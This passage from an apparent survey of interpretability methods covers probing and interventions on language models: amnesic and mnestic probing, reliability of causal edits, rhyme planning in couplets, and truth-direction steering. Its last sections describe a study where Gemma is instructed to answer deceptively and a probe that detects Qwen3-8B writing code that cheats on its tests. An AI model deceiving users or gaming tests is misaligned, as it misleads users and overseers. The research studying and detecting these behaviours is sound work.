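Rodrigues and Kang found that no single probe direction they tested matters more to HRM than a random one. HRM may not use the constraints that the probes read, but several other explanations also fit this result.

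The deletion may have been too small. The formula removes one direction out of 512, without repeating the process. When Rodrigues and Kang trained the same Sudoku probe from different random starts, the directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.71, where 1 means identical. At that similarity, removing one direction leaves about 70 per cent of the length of the other. A new probe and HRM's later steps could therefore probably still read the violations after the deletion.

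Redundant copies can also hide an effect, especially when the measure is accuracy. Suppose two directions each add 3 to the lead of the correct digit's logit over the next best. Deleting one cuts the lead from 6 to 3, but the same digit still wins, so accuracy doesn't change. For this reason, Elazar and colleagues also measured how far the whole distribution over words shifted. That shift was tiny for phrase boundaries as well, so their null result is stronger than it would be with accuracy alone.

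Linear deletion can leave information behind in a nonlinear form. When Elazar and colleagues deleted part-of-speech information from any one of BERT's first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on later layers scored only about 6 to 13 points below normal. The edited layer must have kept information about parts of speech in a form that a linear probe could not read but that later layers could make linearly readable again.

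*Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) tested the inference on a task whose relevant properties were known. "Every dog barks" implies "every poodle barks", but "some dog barks" does not imply "some poodle barks". Whether the implication holds depends on how the swapped nouns are related and on the monotonicity of the rest of the sentence, meaning whether it allows a narrower or a broader noun. The paper applied INLP to the last hidden state of a RoBERTa network (a relative of BERT) that answered 79.8 per cent of such questions correctly.

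Deleting the relation between the nouns changed accuracy by 0.06 points, deleting monotonicity by −0.09, and deleting the combination of both by 0.32. By the usual reasoning, the network used neither of the properties that determine the answer. It might have relied on some other clue in the sentences, but that can't explain why deleting the correct answer itself lowered accuracy by only 1.57 points.

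After that deletion, a linear probe for the answer scored about 41 per cent, while the network's own classifier still scored 78 per cent. A purely linear classifier could not do this, because it would itself be a linear probe with 78 per cent accuracy. The information must have survived, either in a nonlinear form or in directions that INLP had missed. Rozanova and colleagues attribute its survival to redundancy and to the small number of directions removed, which was small because each property has only two or three classes. In a second RoBERTa network, however, deleting the answer did lower the classifier's accuracy by 16.53 points.

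The same weakness affects BERT's phrase boundaries, where INLP removed only 36 and 22 directions. The random control does not help in such cases, because Rozanova and colleagues found that removing a few random directions never had any effect. A deletion that matches the control may therefore have been too small.

### Keeping only what the probe reads

Rozanova and colleagues propose the opposite operation, which they call mnestic probing. It deletes everything except the directions that the probes found. If P is the matrix that projects onto the null space, then

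amnesic: h′ = Ph

mnestic: h″ = (I − P)h

In the two-number example, one round turns the plural average (2, 1) into (1.2, 1.6) and the singular average (−2, 1) into (−0.24, −0.32). Both results lie along the probe's direction, with all other components removed. Amnesic probing tests whether the probe's directions are necessary for the task, and mnestic probing tests whether they are sufficient. Redundant copies of the information elsewhere in the hidden state can hide an effect in the amnesic test but not in the mnestic test, which deletes them.

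The researchers added the probe directions back step by step and measured accuracy after each step. Accuracy rose sharply at once with the directions for the answer, or for the combination of both properties. It rose almost as steeply with the directions for the relation between the nouns. With the directions for monotonicity, it did not rise much faster than with random directions, so the evidence that the network uses monotonicity remains weak.

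Accuracy must eventually return to normal as the mnestic test restores more of the hidden state, so only the speed of recovery is informative. As few as three random directions sometimes restored full accuracy and sometimes did far worse, so a random baseline needs many sets of directions. If a probe's directions also carry a correlated property, the test keeps that property too.

### Completeness and selectivity

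A deletion can fail by leaving some of the property behind or by damaging something else. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2025) measures both kinds of failure with separate validation probes, trained on data that was not used for the edit's own probes. Completeness is how fully an edit changes the targeted property, and selectivity is how little it changes other properties.

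Let P̂ be the validation probe's distribution over the k values of the property after the edit, and P* the distribution that a perfect edit would produce. For an edit that sets the property to a new value, P* puts all the probability on that value. For a deletion, P* is uniform. If δ is the total variation distance, which for two options is the difference between the probabilities of either one, then

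completeness of a new value = 1 − δ(P̂, P*)

completeness of a deletion = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) · δ(P̂, P*)

Suppose the validation probe still assigns "singular" a probability of 0.9 after a deletion. This is 0.4 away from 0.5, so completeness is 1 − 2 · 0.4 = 0.2. Selectivity is 1 minus the shift in the validation probe's distribution for some other property, with the shift scaled so that its maximum is 1. The harmonic mean of the two scores, which Canby and colleagues call reliability, is low whenever either score is low, so an edit that does nothing has poor reliability despite its perfect selectivity.

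An earlier version of the work, Canby and colleagues (2024), gives detailed results for BERT. BERT had to choose between "lock" and "locks" in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ... the door". The methods targeted the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and were meant to leave alone the number of the noun just before the verb, "keys". The table gives the last-layer scores at each method's most reliable setting.

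| Method | What it does to the subject's number | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Deletes it by repeated projection | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Deletes it through as few directions as possible | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Pushes the state to the other side of INLP's probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Follows the gradient of a nonlinear probe towards the other value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

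With every method, stronger edits were more complete but eventually less selective. The best method also depended on the layer. In the earlier version, gradient methods such as FGSM were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. The published version concludes that nonlinear methods are almost always more reliable than linear ones.

A positive result is weaker evidence when the intervention has low selectivity. If FGSM changes the verb from "locks" to "lock", the cause may be the change to BERT's encoding of the grammatical number of "boy", or a disturbance to its encoding of the number of "keys". Low completeness makes a null result less informative, because INLP may have left behind information about the subject's number that BERT can still use.

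INLP and AlterRep used the same probes, so comparing them shows how much the choice of intervention can matter. At most settings, AlterRep reduced BERT's accuracy from 98.6 per cent almost to zero, so BERT nearly always chose the wrong form of the verb. This is strong evidence that the later computation depends on the directions those probes found. Even a perfect deletion would at most leave BERT guessing, and INLP's deletion was far from perfect. A researcher who relied on INLP alone could have underestimated how much BERT uses the subject's number.

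Canby and colleagues point out that every subject in an English sentence has number, so deleting number produces hidden states unlike any that the validation probes saw in training. The low completeness of INLP and RLACE may partly reflect how probes behave on these unfamiliar states. Completeness also measures only what a validation probe can read, which may be more or less than what the network can use.

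For HRM, a stronger test would change the recorded violation instead of deleting it. An experimenter could push a cell's hidden state from "repeated in its row" to "not repeated", then use fresh probes to check that the edit changed this reading but not the digit in the cell. If the edit was nearly complete and HRM still revised the cell as before, that would be evidence that HRM does not use the information the probes read.

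## Rhyming couplets: the same readout, different causes

To write a rhyming couplet, a language model must end the second line with a word that rhymes with the last word of the first. After "She felt a sudden sense of fright," it might write "and hoped that dawn would end the night." The model could choose "night" when it reaches the end of the line, by looking back at "fright", or it could choose the rhyme before it starts the line and pick the other words to lead up to it. Both methods can produce the same couplet, so telling them apart requires looking at the hidden states.

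In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They concentrated on the newline, the last token before the second line begins. If the model has already selected a rhyme by then, the information must be in the hidden states at the newline or earlier.

They define two kinds of evidence. A layer and position contain a planning-compatible representation if a probe can predict the second line's final word substantially better from the hidden state there than from those at other positions. The layer and position are a causally active planning site if replacing that hidden state with one from a run aimed at a different rhyme substantially redirects the output towards that rhyme. Neither definition sets a numerical threshold.

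### Predicting the rhyme from the newline

Ma and Rui used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to generate 1,200 couplets on varied topics. They removed the second lines, had the model under study write its own, and saved its hidden states. For each layer and position, they trained a linear probe on 1,000 couplets to predict the last word of the model's line. They tested each probe on the other 200, checking whether its top five words included the correct one and whether its prediction rhymed.

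As a control, they trained similar probes on ordinary text from the Pile, a large collection of documents. Accuracy fell steadily as the predicted token got farther away, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than a baseline that used only word frequencies. In the couplets, the rhyme came an average of eight tokens after the newline, but probes at the newline predicted it far better than the control probes predicted tokens at that distance.

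The two tasks are not equally hard, because knowing that the first line ends in "fright" narrows down the last word of the second. Comparing probes within the couplets avoids this problem. Probes at the rhyme word ("fright") and at the newline did much better than probes at the first few tokens of the second line, even though those tokens are closer to the predicted word.

The advantage of the newline over the first token of the second line grew with model size. In Gemma-3, it rose from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter (1B) model to 0.38 in the 27B model, on a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the models up to 8B showed no clear advantage, but the largest model in each family did. Ma and Rui reported the layer with the largest gap for each model, which favours positive values because some layers will show a gap by chance, so the small gaps are less reliable than the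 large ones.

By this measure, the largest models in the three families look alike. Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B all have a planning-compatible representation at the newline.

### Replacing the hidden state at the newline

For the patching experiments, Ma and Rui wrote five pairs of prompts whose first lines differed only in the last word: fright and fear, grief and pain, bliss and joy, doom and dread, dark and night. Each prompt also supplied the first few words of the second line. They patched hidden states from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, one position at a time. A patch counted as a success if the second line then rhymed with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear". For each layer and position, they sampled 20 lines per pair, or 100 in total.

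In Gemma-3-27B, patching the rhyme word worked in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30 of 62. Patching the newline began to work at about the same depth, a change Ma and Rui call a handoff. Its success rate peaked at 63 per cent at layer 33 (95 per cent interval 48 to 78). A patch can affect only the computation that follows it, so after about layer 30 the rhyme depended mainly on the newline's state.

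Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B showed no handoff from the rhyme word to the newline. Patching the rhyme word remained effective across the layers, while patching the newline had almost no effect at any layer. The table shows how often the second line took the new rhyme when Ma and Rui patched all layers at once.

| Model | Rhyme word patched (%) | Newline patched (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
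| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |

The two figures for Gemma-3-27B add up to more than 100 because patching the rhyme word also changes what the newline copies from it. In the other 13 models, patching the newline produced the new rhyme in at most 7 per cent of lines. Even this may be chance, since one of the models that reached 7 per cent was the smallest Qwen3, in which patching the rhyme word succeeded only 1 per cent of the time.

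To check that the new rhyme came from the information in the patch, Ma and Rui replaced the rhyme word's state with zeros or with a state from an unrelated sentence about the weather. Both replacements produced the new rhyme very rarely, if at all.

They also repeated the comparison by steering with the average difference between lines from two rhyme groups, using ten groups and 100 first lines for each. In Gemma-3-27B, steering at the newline in layers 30 to 40 produced the intended rhyme in 85 to 95 per cent of lines. In the other two large models, steering worked at the rhyme word but not at the newline.

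### Copying a rhyme without using it

Ma and Rui point out that attention alone could make the rhyme decodable at the newline. An attention head gives each position it can see a weight a_j, with the weights adding up to 1, and writes a weighted sum into the current hidden state:

head output at the newline = Σ_j a_j · V · h_j

Here h_j is the hidden state at position j, and V is a matrix learned in training. If the weight on "fright" is 0.99, the output is almost entirely a transformed copy of the state at "fright". A probe may then be able to read the "-ight" sound from the newline and predict "night".

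For this copy to affect the rhyme, a head at a later position must attend to the newline, and later computation must use what that head retrieves. But later heads can also attend directly to "fright". If they do that instead, the copy would be like the number h2 in network A, which a probe could read perfectly although the network did not use it.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) found an unused difference of this kind in Gemma 2 2B, a smaller and older model. He compared pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line, which set the rhyme for the fourth. The hidden states at the following newline differed between the two poems, with a cosine similarity as low as 0.925. Yet when he replaced the newline's state at every layer with the state from the other poem, the fourth line took the new rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without the patch.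 The increase could be due to chance, and the experiment was large enough to detect a success rate of 1.4 per cent.

Edits at this newline can still strongly affect the text. When Jacopin steered there towards a particular word, that word began the fourth line in 703 of 720 samples, but the steering did not redirect the rhyme at the end of the line. A change in the words after an edited newline is therefore not enough to show that the model stores its rhyme there.

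### Five heads that carry the rhyme

In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced how information about the rhyme reaches the newline. They ranked the attention heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly they attended from the newline to the rhyme word. The top three heads had attention weights of about 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95.

They then used path patching, which tests one route through a network while leaving the others unchanged. It has two stages:

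1. Run the model on the "fright" prompt, replacing only the hidden state at the rhyme word with the one from the "fear" prompt. Record what each chosen head writes at the newline.
2. Run the model on the unmodified "fright" prompt and insert the recorded head outputs at the newline.

In the second run, the rhyme word still has its original state. Information about "fear" can reach the output only through the chosen heads and the newline.

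Patching the top five heads made the second line take the new rhyme 57 per cent of the time. Replacing the newline's entire hidden state at the best layer had done so 63 per cent of the time, so the five heads recovered about 90 per cent of that effect. Patching randomly chosen heads or heads that attended to the comma had no effect. Neither did patching the other main component of each layer, which processes each position separately.

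Testing heads only one at a time would have been misleading. In a simpler version of the experiment, Ma and Rui took the head outputs directly from the "fear" run. Patching any one head had no measurable effect and patching the top two or three had almost none, but patching five produced the new rhyme in 46 per cent of lines. When fewer heads were patched, the unpatched ones may have supplied enough of the old rhyme to outweigh the new one.

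The 90 per cent figure is imprecise because it comes from the same five pairs of prompts, and its interval extends past 100 per cent. Five heads also gave the best result of all the set sizes tried, whereas 15 heads produced the new rhyme in only 32 per cent of lines. Ranking heads by attention could miss some that attend weakly but still matter.

### Small samples and spare copies

The patching experiments used only five pairs of prompts, and success rates varied widely between them, from 40 to 90 per cent at layer 33 of Gemma-3-27B. Sampling 20 lines per pair makes each pair's rate more precise but does not show how the model would respond to other rhymes. The steering experiment used many more prompts and showed the same contrast between the three large models, so the contrast is unlikely to depend on the choice of pairs.

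Redundancy makes the individual results harder to interpret. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) prevented Gemma3 27B from attending to chosen tokens while it wrote the second line. The model could still rhyme well when they blocked either the rhyme word or the newline, but not when they blocked both. So although patching shows that the newline's state can determine the rhyme, the model can rhyme well without it if the rhyme word is available.

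Spare copies of the rhyme information could also hide an effect in the models where patching the newline failed. The rhyme word still carried the old rhyme in those tests, so if later positions combine information from both tokens, the rhyme word may have outweighed the newline. The near-zero rates show that the newline could not override the rhyme word, but they don't rule out a smaller contribution. A plan spread over several tokens could also survive a patch to any one of them.

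In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the rhyme word in later layers still produced the new rhyme, even though the newline had probably already copied the old one by then. This is some evidence that the newline does not contribute much to the rhyme. A more direct test would block attention to the rhyme word and then patch the newline.

### A planned word in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Interest in the newline began with *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The study used a transcoder, a second network that approximates part of the model's computation with 30 million features that are easier to interpret.

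Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline before the second line. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed both features and added one for "green", trying this edit at one position at a time. The edit changed the final word only when they made it at the newline.

The words leading up to the rhyme also changed to suit the new rhyming word. The "rabbit" features promoted other features that are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude could produce "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead.

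In a further test on 25 poems, the researchers added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the planning site, and Claude ended the line with the chosen word 70 per cent of the time. After a line about the moon's "gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". This shows that adding the feature can lead Claude to the chosen word. It is weaker evidence of how Claude normally plans a line, because "green" does not rhyme with "light" and Claude would have had little reason to plan it there. The "rabbit" and "habit" features are better evidence, since Claude activated them without any edit.

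Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed these features in the other poems, or Claude does not always plan. Maar and colleagues note that Lindsey's team also did not analyse the last word of the first line, so the experiments do not show whether Claude could also have taken the rhyme from that word.

The "rabbit" feature they found is also more specific than what Ma and Rui found, because it represents a particular word. A newline that carries only the sound "-ight" limits the choice of rhyme without determining the word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer two Gemma models between "night" and "light" at the newline. This changed the probability of a given word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B, less than the effect of steering between rhyme sounds.

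### Whether the other words prepare for the rhyme

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) require two things of a planning representation. It must cause the model to produce a particular word or concept later (forward planning), and it must cause the model to write a context that makes this word fit (backward planning). For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to write "an" before "accountant". In Qwen3 14B, features for "accountant" were active before the article and helped the model choose "an" over "a".

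Hanna and Ameisen traced how Qwen3 models with up to 14B parameters produce rhyming couplets and found that the larger ones begin the second line with little planning. As that line nears its end, features that detect this cause the model to attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. This fits Ma and Rui's finding that Qwen3 models rely on the rhyme word.

To test for planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthened those from another couplet. The 8B and 14B models produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. Without steering, the 14B model rhymed correctly about 60 per cent of the time. Steering also changed words before the rhyme in the second line.

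But a line changed by steering does not necessarily lead up to the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and the steered lines and had the model generate it again with the steering still on. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the steered words had not made that rhyme more likely. When they turned the steering off, the model still completed the steered lines with the original rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time. They concluded that the models plan forward but show little backward planning in couplets.

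Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion after testing 23 models with between 1B and 32B parameters. They steered at the rhyme word or the newline, whichever worked better. In most models, the target rhyme then appeared about as often as correct rhymes did without steering. For example, Gemma2 9B first continued "Soaring above" with "where true joy will sing", but wrote "bathed in golden light" when steered towards "-ight".

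To test whether the earlier words prepare for the rhyme, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply a last word. For instance, the model might see only "And stood for years, enduring every". If it had written those words to lead up to a rhyme with "brick", it should choose "trick" or another word with that sound more often than chance. All 23 models passed this test, and most lines written under steering led to the new rhyme at a similar rate.

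A shared topic could produce part of this effect without any planning. A first line ending in "light" may lead to a second line about darkness, for which "night" is a likely ending even in prose. The steered lines are better evidence of planning because their first lines were written for a different rhyme, but the steering vectors could still carry some of the topics common in lines with the target rhyme.

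In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues also found two attention heads that use the steered information while the model writes the second line. They examined four couplets at points where steering changed the next word. When they gave only these two heads the outputs they had under steering, they recovered 59 to 93 per cent of the change in logits. The heads attended to both the rhyme word and the newline. This is direct evidence that the rhyme affects words before the last one, at least in this model.

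### Evidence and definitions

Three of the studies that tested Qwen3 models reach different conclusions about them, partly because they ask for different things.

| Study | Evidence of planning | Result for couplets in Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and Rui | Patching the newline redirects the rhyme | No planning site at the newline in models up to 32B |
| Hanna and Ameisen | A state causes both the later word and a context that makes it fit | Forward planning in the 8B and 14B models, little backward planning |
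| Maar and colleagues | Steering at the end of the first line changes the rhyme, and the earlier words favour it | Planning in every model tested |

Ma and Rui largely agree with Maar and colleagues about where steering works. Both groups find that it works at the rhyme word in the Qwen3 and Llama models, with little effect at the newline, and that it has a strong effect at the newline in Gemma3 27B. They disagree about whether a model that relies on the rhyme word is planning. Maar and colleagues count the state at "fright" as a representation of the coming rhyme, while Ma and Rui treat it as part of the input that the model consults later.

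No patching experiment can settle this question, because it concerns the meaning of "planning". Ma and Rui's definition also leaves it open. Taken literally, the definition counts the rhyme word as a causally active planning site in almost every model, since patching that word redirects the rhyme. In practice, they exclude the rhyme word by looking for a site at the newline. They have good reason to, because replacing the state at "fright" with the one for "fear" is much like changing the prompt. It shows that the model uses the first line, which any method of rhyming requires.

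Hanna and Ameisen found little sign that Qwen3 models choose earlier words to suit the rhyme, while Maar and colleagues found evidence of this in every model. A difference between their tests could explain the results. Hanna and Ameisen kept the steering on while the model supplied the last word, so the steering could produce the new rhyme from either line and hide a modest contribution from the earlier words. Maar and colleagues removed both the first line and the steering. Applying their test to the lines that Hanna and Ameisen's steering produced would show whether the two studies conflict.

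The results for Claude and for the small open models do not contradict each other either. Jacopin failed to reproduce the newline effect in models with 0.6B to 2.6B parameters, but he presents this as a limit on where the effect occurs. He also used a different method to find features, which selects those that directly promote a rhyme word and might miss a more abstract plan. The patching test did not depend on these features, but he ran it only on Gemma 2 2B.

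Size alone doesn't explain which models use the newline. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. Ma and Rui found no effect in two larger models, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-70B. Differences in architecture or training data might be responsible, but neither group tested this.

Models with similar probe results also responded differently to steering in a study of longer texts. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, trained probes to predict what kind of event would come next in a story, and the probes worked in all four models tested. They then steered two of the models along a probe's direction to change the proportion of social events. This worked in OLMo-3.1-32B but not in Gemma-4-31B, although the probes decoded the next event about equally well in both. The Gemma result came from a pilot with 30 stories per condition,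 so other settings might have worked.

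## Truth and error signals in language models

A probe can often predict from a language model's hidden states whether a statement is true, or whether the model's own answer is correct, even when the model gets the answer wrong. If the model used this information, researchers should be able to change its answers by editing the hidden states, and might even correct its mistakes. So far, they have been more successful at changing answers than at correcting them.

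*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation of how hidden states come to separate true statements from false ones. If true statements in the training text tend to appear near other true statements, telling true from false helps a model predict the words that follow.

### Equally accurate probes with unequal effects

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) compared three ways of finding a truth direction in Meta's LLaMA-2 models, using simple statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan". Logistic regression trains a linear probe on labelled statements. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses no labels and looks for a direction along which statements and their opposites lie far apart. The simplest method subtracts the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones.

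To test each direction, they gave the model two Spanish words with English translations, each labelled TRUE or FALSE, and a third translation to label. They added the direction to the hidden states at the end of false statements and subtracted it at the end of true ones. If D is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), the effect on false statements is

effect = (D_edited − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

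An effect of 0 means the edit changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labelled true ones. The table gives results for the 13-billion-parameter model.

| Training statements | Method | Effect on false statements | Effect on true statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | Difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 |
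| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities and their negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| "Larger than" | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| "Larger than" | Difference of averages | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 |
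| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference of averages | 0.26 | 0.53 |

The three kinds of probe classified the translations with very similar accuracy, but their directions had very different effects. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probes more accurate on translations but their directions less effective. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the methods' effects differed much less. After training on cities, for example, logistic regression had effects of 0.55 and 0.99, compared with 0.58 and 0.89 for the difference of averages.

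An accurate probe can give a poor direction for steering, as a small example shows. Let t be 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, let f be an unrelated property that is also 1 or −1, and let the hidden state be (t + 0.6f, 0.8f). The average state is (1, 0) for true statements and (−1, 0) for false ones. A probe with weights (0.8, −0.6) gives a score of 0.8t, which does not depend on f, and separates true from false with the widest possible margin. Moving the average false state along the probe's direction until its score matches that of the average true state gives (0.28, −0.96). If later layers use only the first number, they receive 0.28 instead of 1. Adding the difference of the averages, (2, 0), to the average false state gives (1, 0), the average for true statements.

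The difference of averages has a built-in advantage because it transfers every property that differs on average between the true and false examples, including properties other than truth. Marks and Tegmark also computed it from probable and improbable text unrelated to facts. Probes trained on that text did worse than chance on some sets of statements, but the direction computed from it still had an effect of 0.70 on false translations. Truth and probability were closely correlated in the translations (r = 0.95), so the model may have responded to either.

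### Steering towards truthful answers

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, compared how accurately probes could separate true answers from false ones with how often the model's own answers were true. They tested LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and trained a probe on the output of each attention head. The best probe was 83.3 per cent accurate, but only 31.6 per cent of the answers the model wrote were true.

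Li and colleagues report a difference of 40 per cent between probe accuracy and the accuracy of the model's answers, but the two tasks differ in difficulty. The probe judges a finished answer, while the model has to produce a true one. A probe that always chose "false" would be right about 56 per cent of the time, because the dataset averages 4.1 false answers and 3.2 true ones per question.

They then steered the model as it wrote, adding a direction to the outputs of the heads with the most accurate probes.

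| Direction added | True answers (%) | Multiple-choice accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 25.7 |
| Random | 32.3 | 25.8 |
| CCS | 34.7 | 26.2 |
| Probe weights | 36.3 | 27.0 |
| Difference of averages | 45.1 | 28.8 |

The difference of averages again had the largest effect. A probe trained on all the heads together was 84.4 per cent accurate, slightly better than the best probe on one head, but steering all the heads produced true answers only 37.1 per cent of the time.

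Steering also made the model answer "I have no comment" more often, which counts as true. But a combined score for truth and informativeness rose from 30.5 to 42.3 per cent, so empty answers explain little of the gain. The improvement was much smaller in the multiple-choice test, which measures whether the model gives the true answer the highest probability.

For the best direction, Li and colleagues moved each chosen head's output 20 standard deviations along that direction, far beyond the values it normally takes. The experiment therefore shows that such edits can make the model's answers more truthful, but not that these directions normally determine how truthful the model is.

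### Splitting a truth probe into features

Tiwari and colleagues asked which parts of a truth direction affect a model's answers. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and instructed it to answer deceptively, and it replied True or False. Using Bürger and colleagues' method, they found a direction w at layer 20 along which a random true statement scored higher than a random false one 98 per cent of the time. Removing the whole direction changed the answer on 18.1 per cent of statements, so the answers depend on something in it.

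To divide the direction into parts, they used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16,384 features. If f_i is the activity of feature i and d_i is its direction, then

h ≈ Σ f_i · d_i

w · h ≈ Σ f_i · (w · d_i)

The probe ranking orders features by |w · d_i|, which measures how closely a feature's direction d_i aligns with the probe's direction w. The gradient ranking orders them by the average of |∂M/∂f_i|, where M = logit(True) − logit(False). This average measures how much a small change in a feature's activity would change the margin between the two answers.

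The two rankings had little in common. Their top 100 lists shared 12 features, and the overlap stayed between 11 and 14 per cent for lists of 16 to 200 features. The overlap was well above chance, which would put fewer than one feature in both lists of 100, but the rank correlation was only 0.10.

Tiwari and colleagues then compared three groups of equal size. Shared features came near the top of both rankings, probe-only features came near the top of the probe ranking alone, and the third group was random. They ablated each group by subtracting its contribution from the hidden state:

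h′ = h − Σ f_i · d_i, summed over the group

This subtraction leaves in place whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, so it avoids the reconstruction error that complicated the experiments on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model.

Ablating 16 shared features changed the model's answer on 13 per cent of statements, and ablating 54 changed it on 27 per cent. Ablating probe-only features changed it on 6 per cent, and ablating random features on 1 per cent. The probe's own reading, however, shifted more when the probe-only features were ablated (by 0.24 in relative terms) than when the shared ones were (0.05). The model still gave a valid True or False every time.

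The size of the edit does not explain the difference. The 16 features most aligned with the probe made up 13.9 per cent of the hidden state's length, against 5.7 per cent for the shared features, yet removing them changed fewer answers. When the researchers ranked features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2 against 8.5 per cent, and random features stayed at 1 per cent.

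### Control of the answer without honesty

In a test on 800 statements, ablating 16 shared features changed 86 answers from True to False and 4 from False to True. Part of this imbalance arose because the model had answered True 710 times and False only 90 times before the ablation, so far more answers could change to False. Relative to these totals, the ablation still favoured False, but less strongly, flipping 12.1 per cent of the True answers and 4.4 per cent of the False ones.

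To make the model honest, an edit would have to raise the margin M for true statements and lower it for false ones. This ablation mostly lowered it for both. Changing an answer from True to False corrected a deceptive answer when the statement was false, but made a correct answer wrong when the statement was true. Accuracy fell from 40.3 to 33.0 per cent, which means about 74 of the changes made a correct answer wrong and only about 16 made a wrong answer correct.

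Tiwari and colleagues explain that the shared features carry evidence for True, so removing them pushes the answer towards False. The edit therefore controls which word the model gives without making it more honest. Before the edit, the model answered True to about nine statements in ten. It was not consistently lying, since its accuracy would then have been near zero.

The effect also varied by subject. In a separate sample with 70 statements per category, the ablation changed 24.3 per cent of answers about Spanish translations but none about which class an animal belongs to. In some categories, the margin may already have been too large for a small edit to reverse.

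### Whether the selection builds in the result

An answer flips when M changes sign, and the gradient ranking selects features by their influence on M. The shared features therefore have an advantage over the probe-only group, which excludes the features with the largest gradients. Testing on separate statements does not remove this advantage. A better check is to ablate features selected by gradient alone, which Tiwari and colleagues did with 16 features in each group.

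| Features ablated | Answers changed (%) | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by contribution to the probe's reading | 17.6 | 0.399 |
| Shared | 12.1 | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 0.164 |
| Largest gradients | 5.4 | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.002 |

Removing the features with the largest gradients changed only 5.4 per cent of answers, so selection by gradient alone does not explain the result for the shared features. But this gradient ranking is a weak comparison because it ignores how active a feature is. To a first approximation, removing feature i changes M by −f_i · ∂M/∂f_i, so removing a feature with a large gradient but no activity has no effect.

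A fairer comparison would rank features by this product and form two groups with the same predicted effect on M, one closely aligned with the probe and one not. If both groups changed the same number of answers, alignment with the probe would provide no information beyond the gradient. If the aligned group changed more answers, the probe would have helped to find features that the model uses.

For the first row of the table, Tiwari and colleagues selected features without using gradients. They trained a program to reproduce the probe's reading from a few features, based on both alignment and activity. Only 3 of the 16 selected features were among the 16 most aligned. Removing these 16 features changed almost as many answers as removing the whole truth direction, and also shifted the probe's reading the most. So groups of features that shift the reading more do not always change fewer answers.

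This result narrows the paper's conclusion. The features that contribute most to the probe's reading had the largest effect on the answer of any group tested, although a feature whose direction resembles the probe's may have little effect. The evidence comes from one model, one layer and one SAE.

The method also depends on the SAE capturing the probe's signal. In a second test, Tiwari and colleagues used a probe that detects when Qwen3-8B writes code that cheats on its tests. The SAE preserved only 26 per cent of this probe's score. Ablating the aligned features changed about a third of the probe's predictions on the SAE's reconstruction, but almost none on the model's real hidden states.

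### Medical errors that steering did not correct

*The Geometry of Truth* and the Gemma study showed that researchers could change a model's judgement of a statement. Correcting a long chain of reasoning is harder. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) studied wrong answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave to medical exam questions, focusing on questions that the model answered correctly in at least 6 of 10 attempts. He calls its long wrong answers to these questions "overthinking", without making any claim about their cause.

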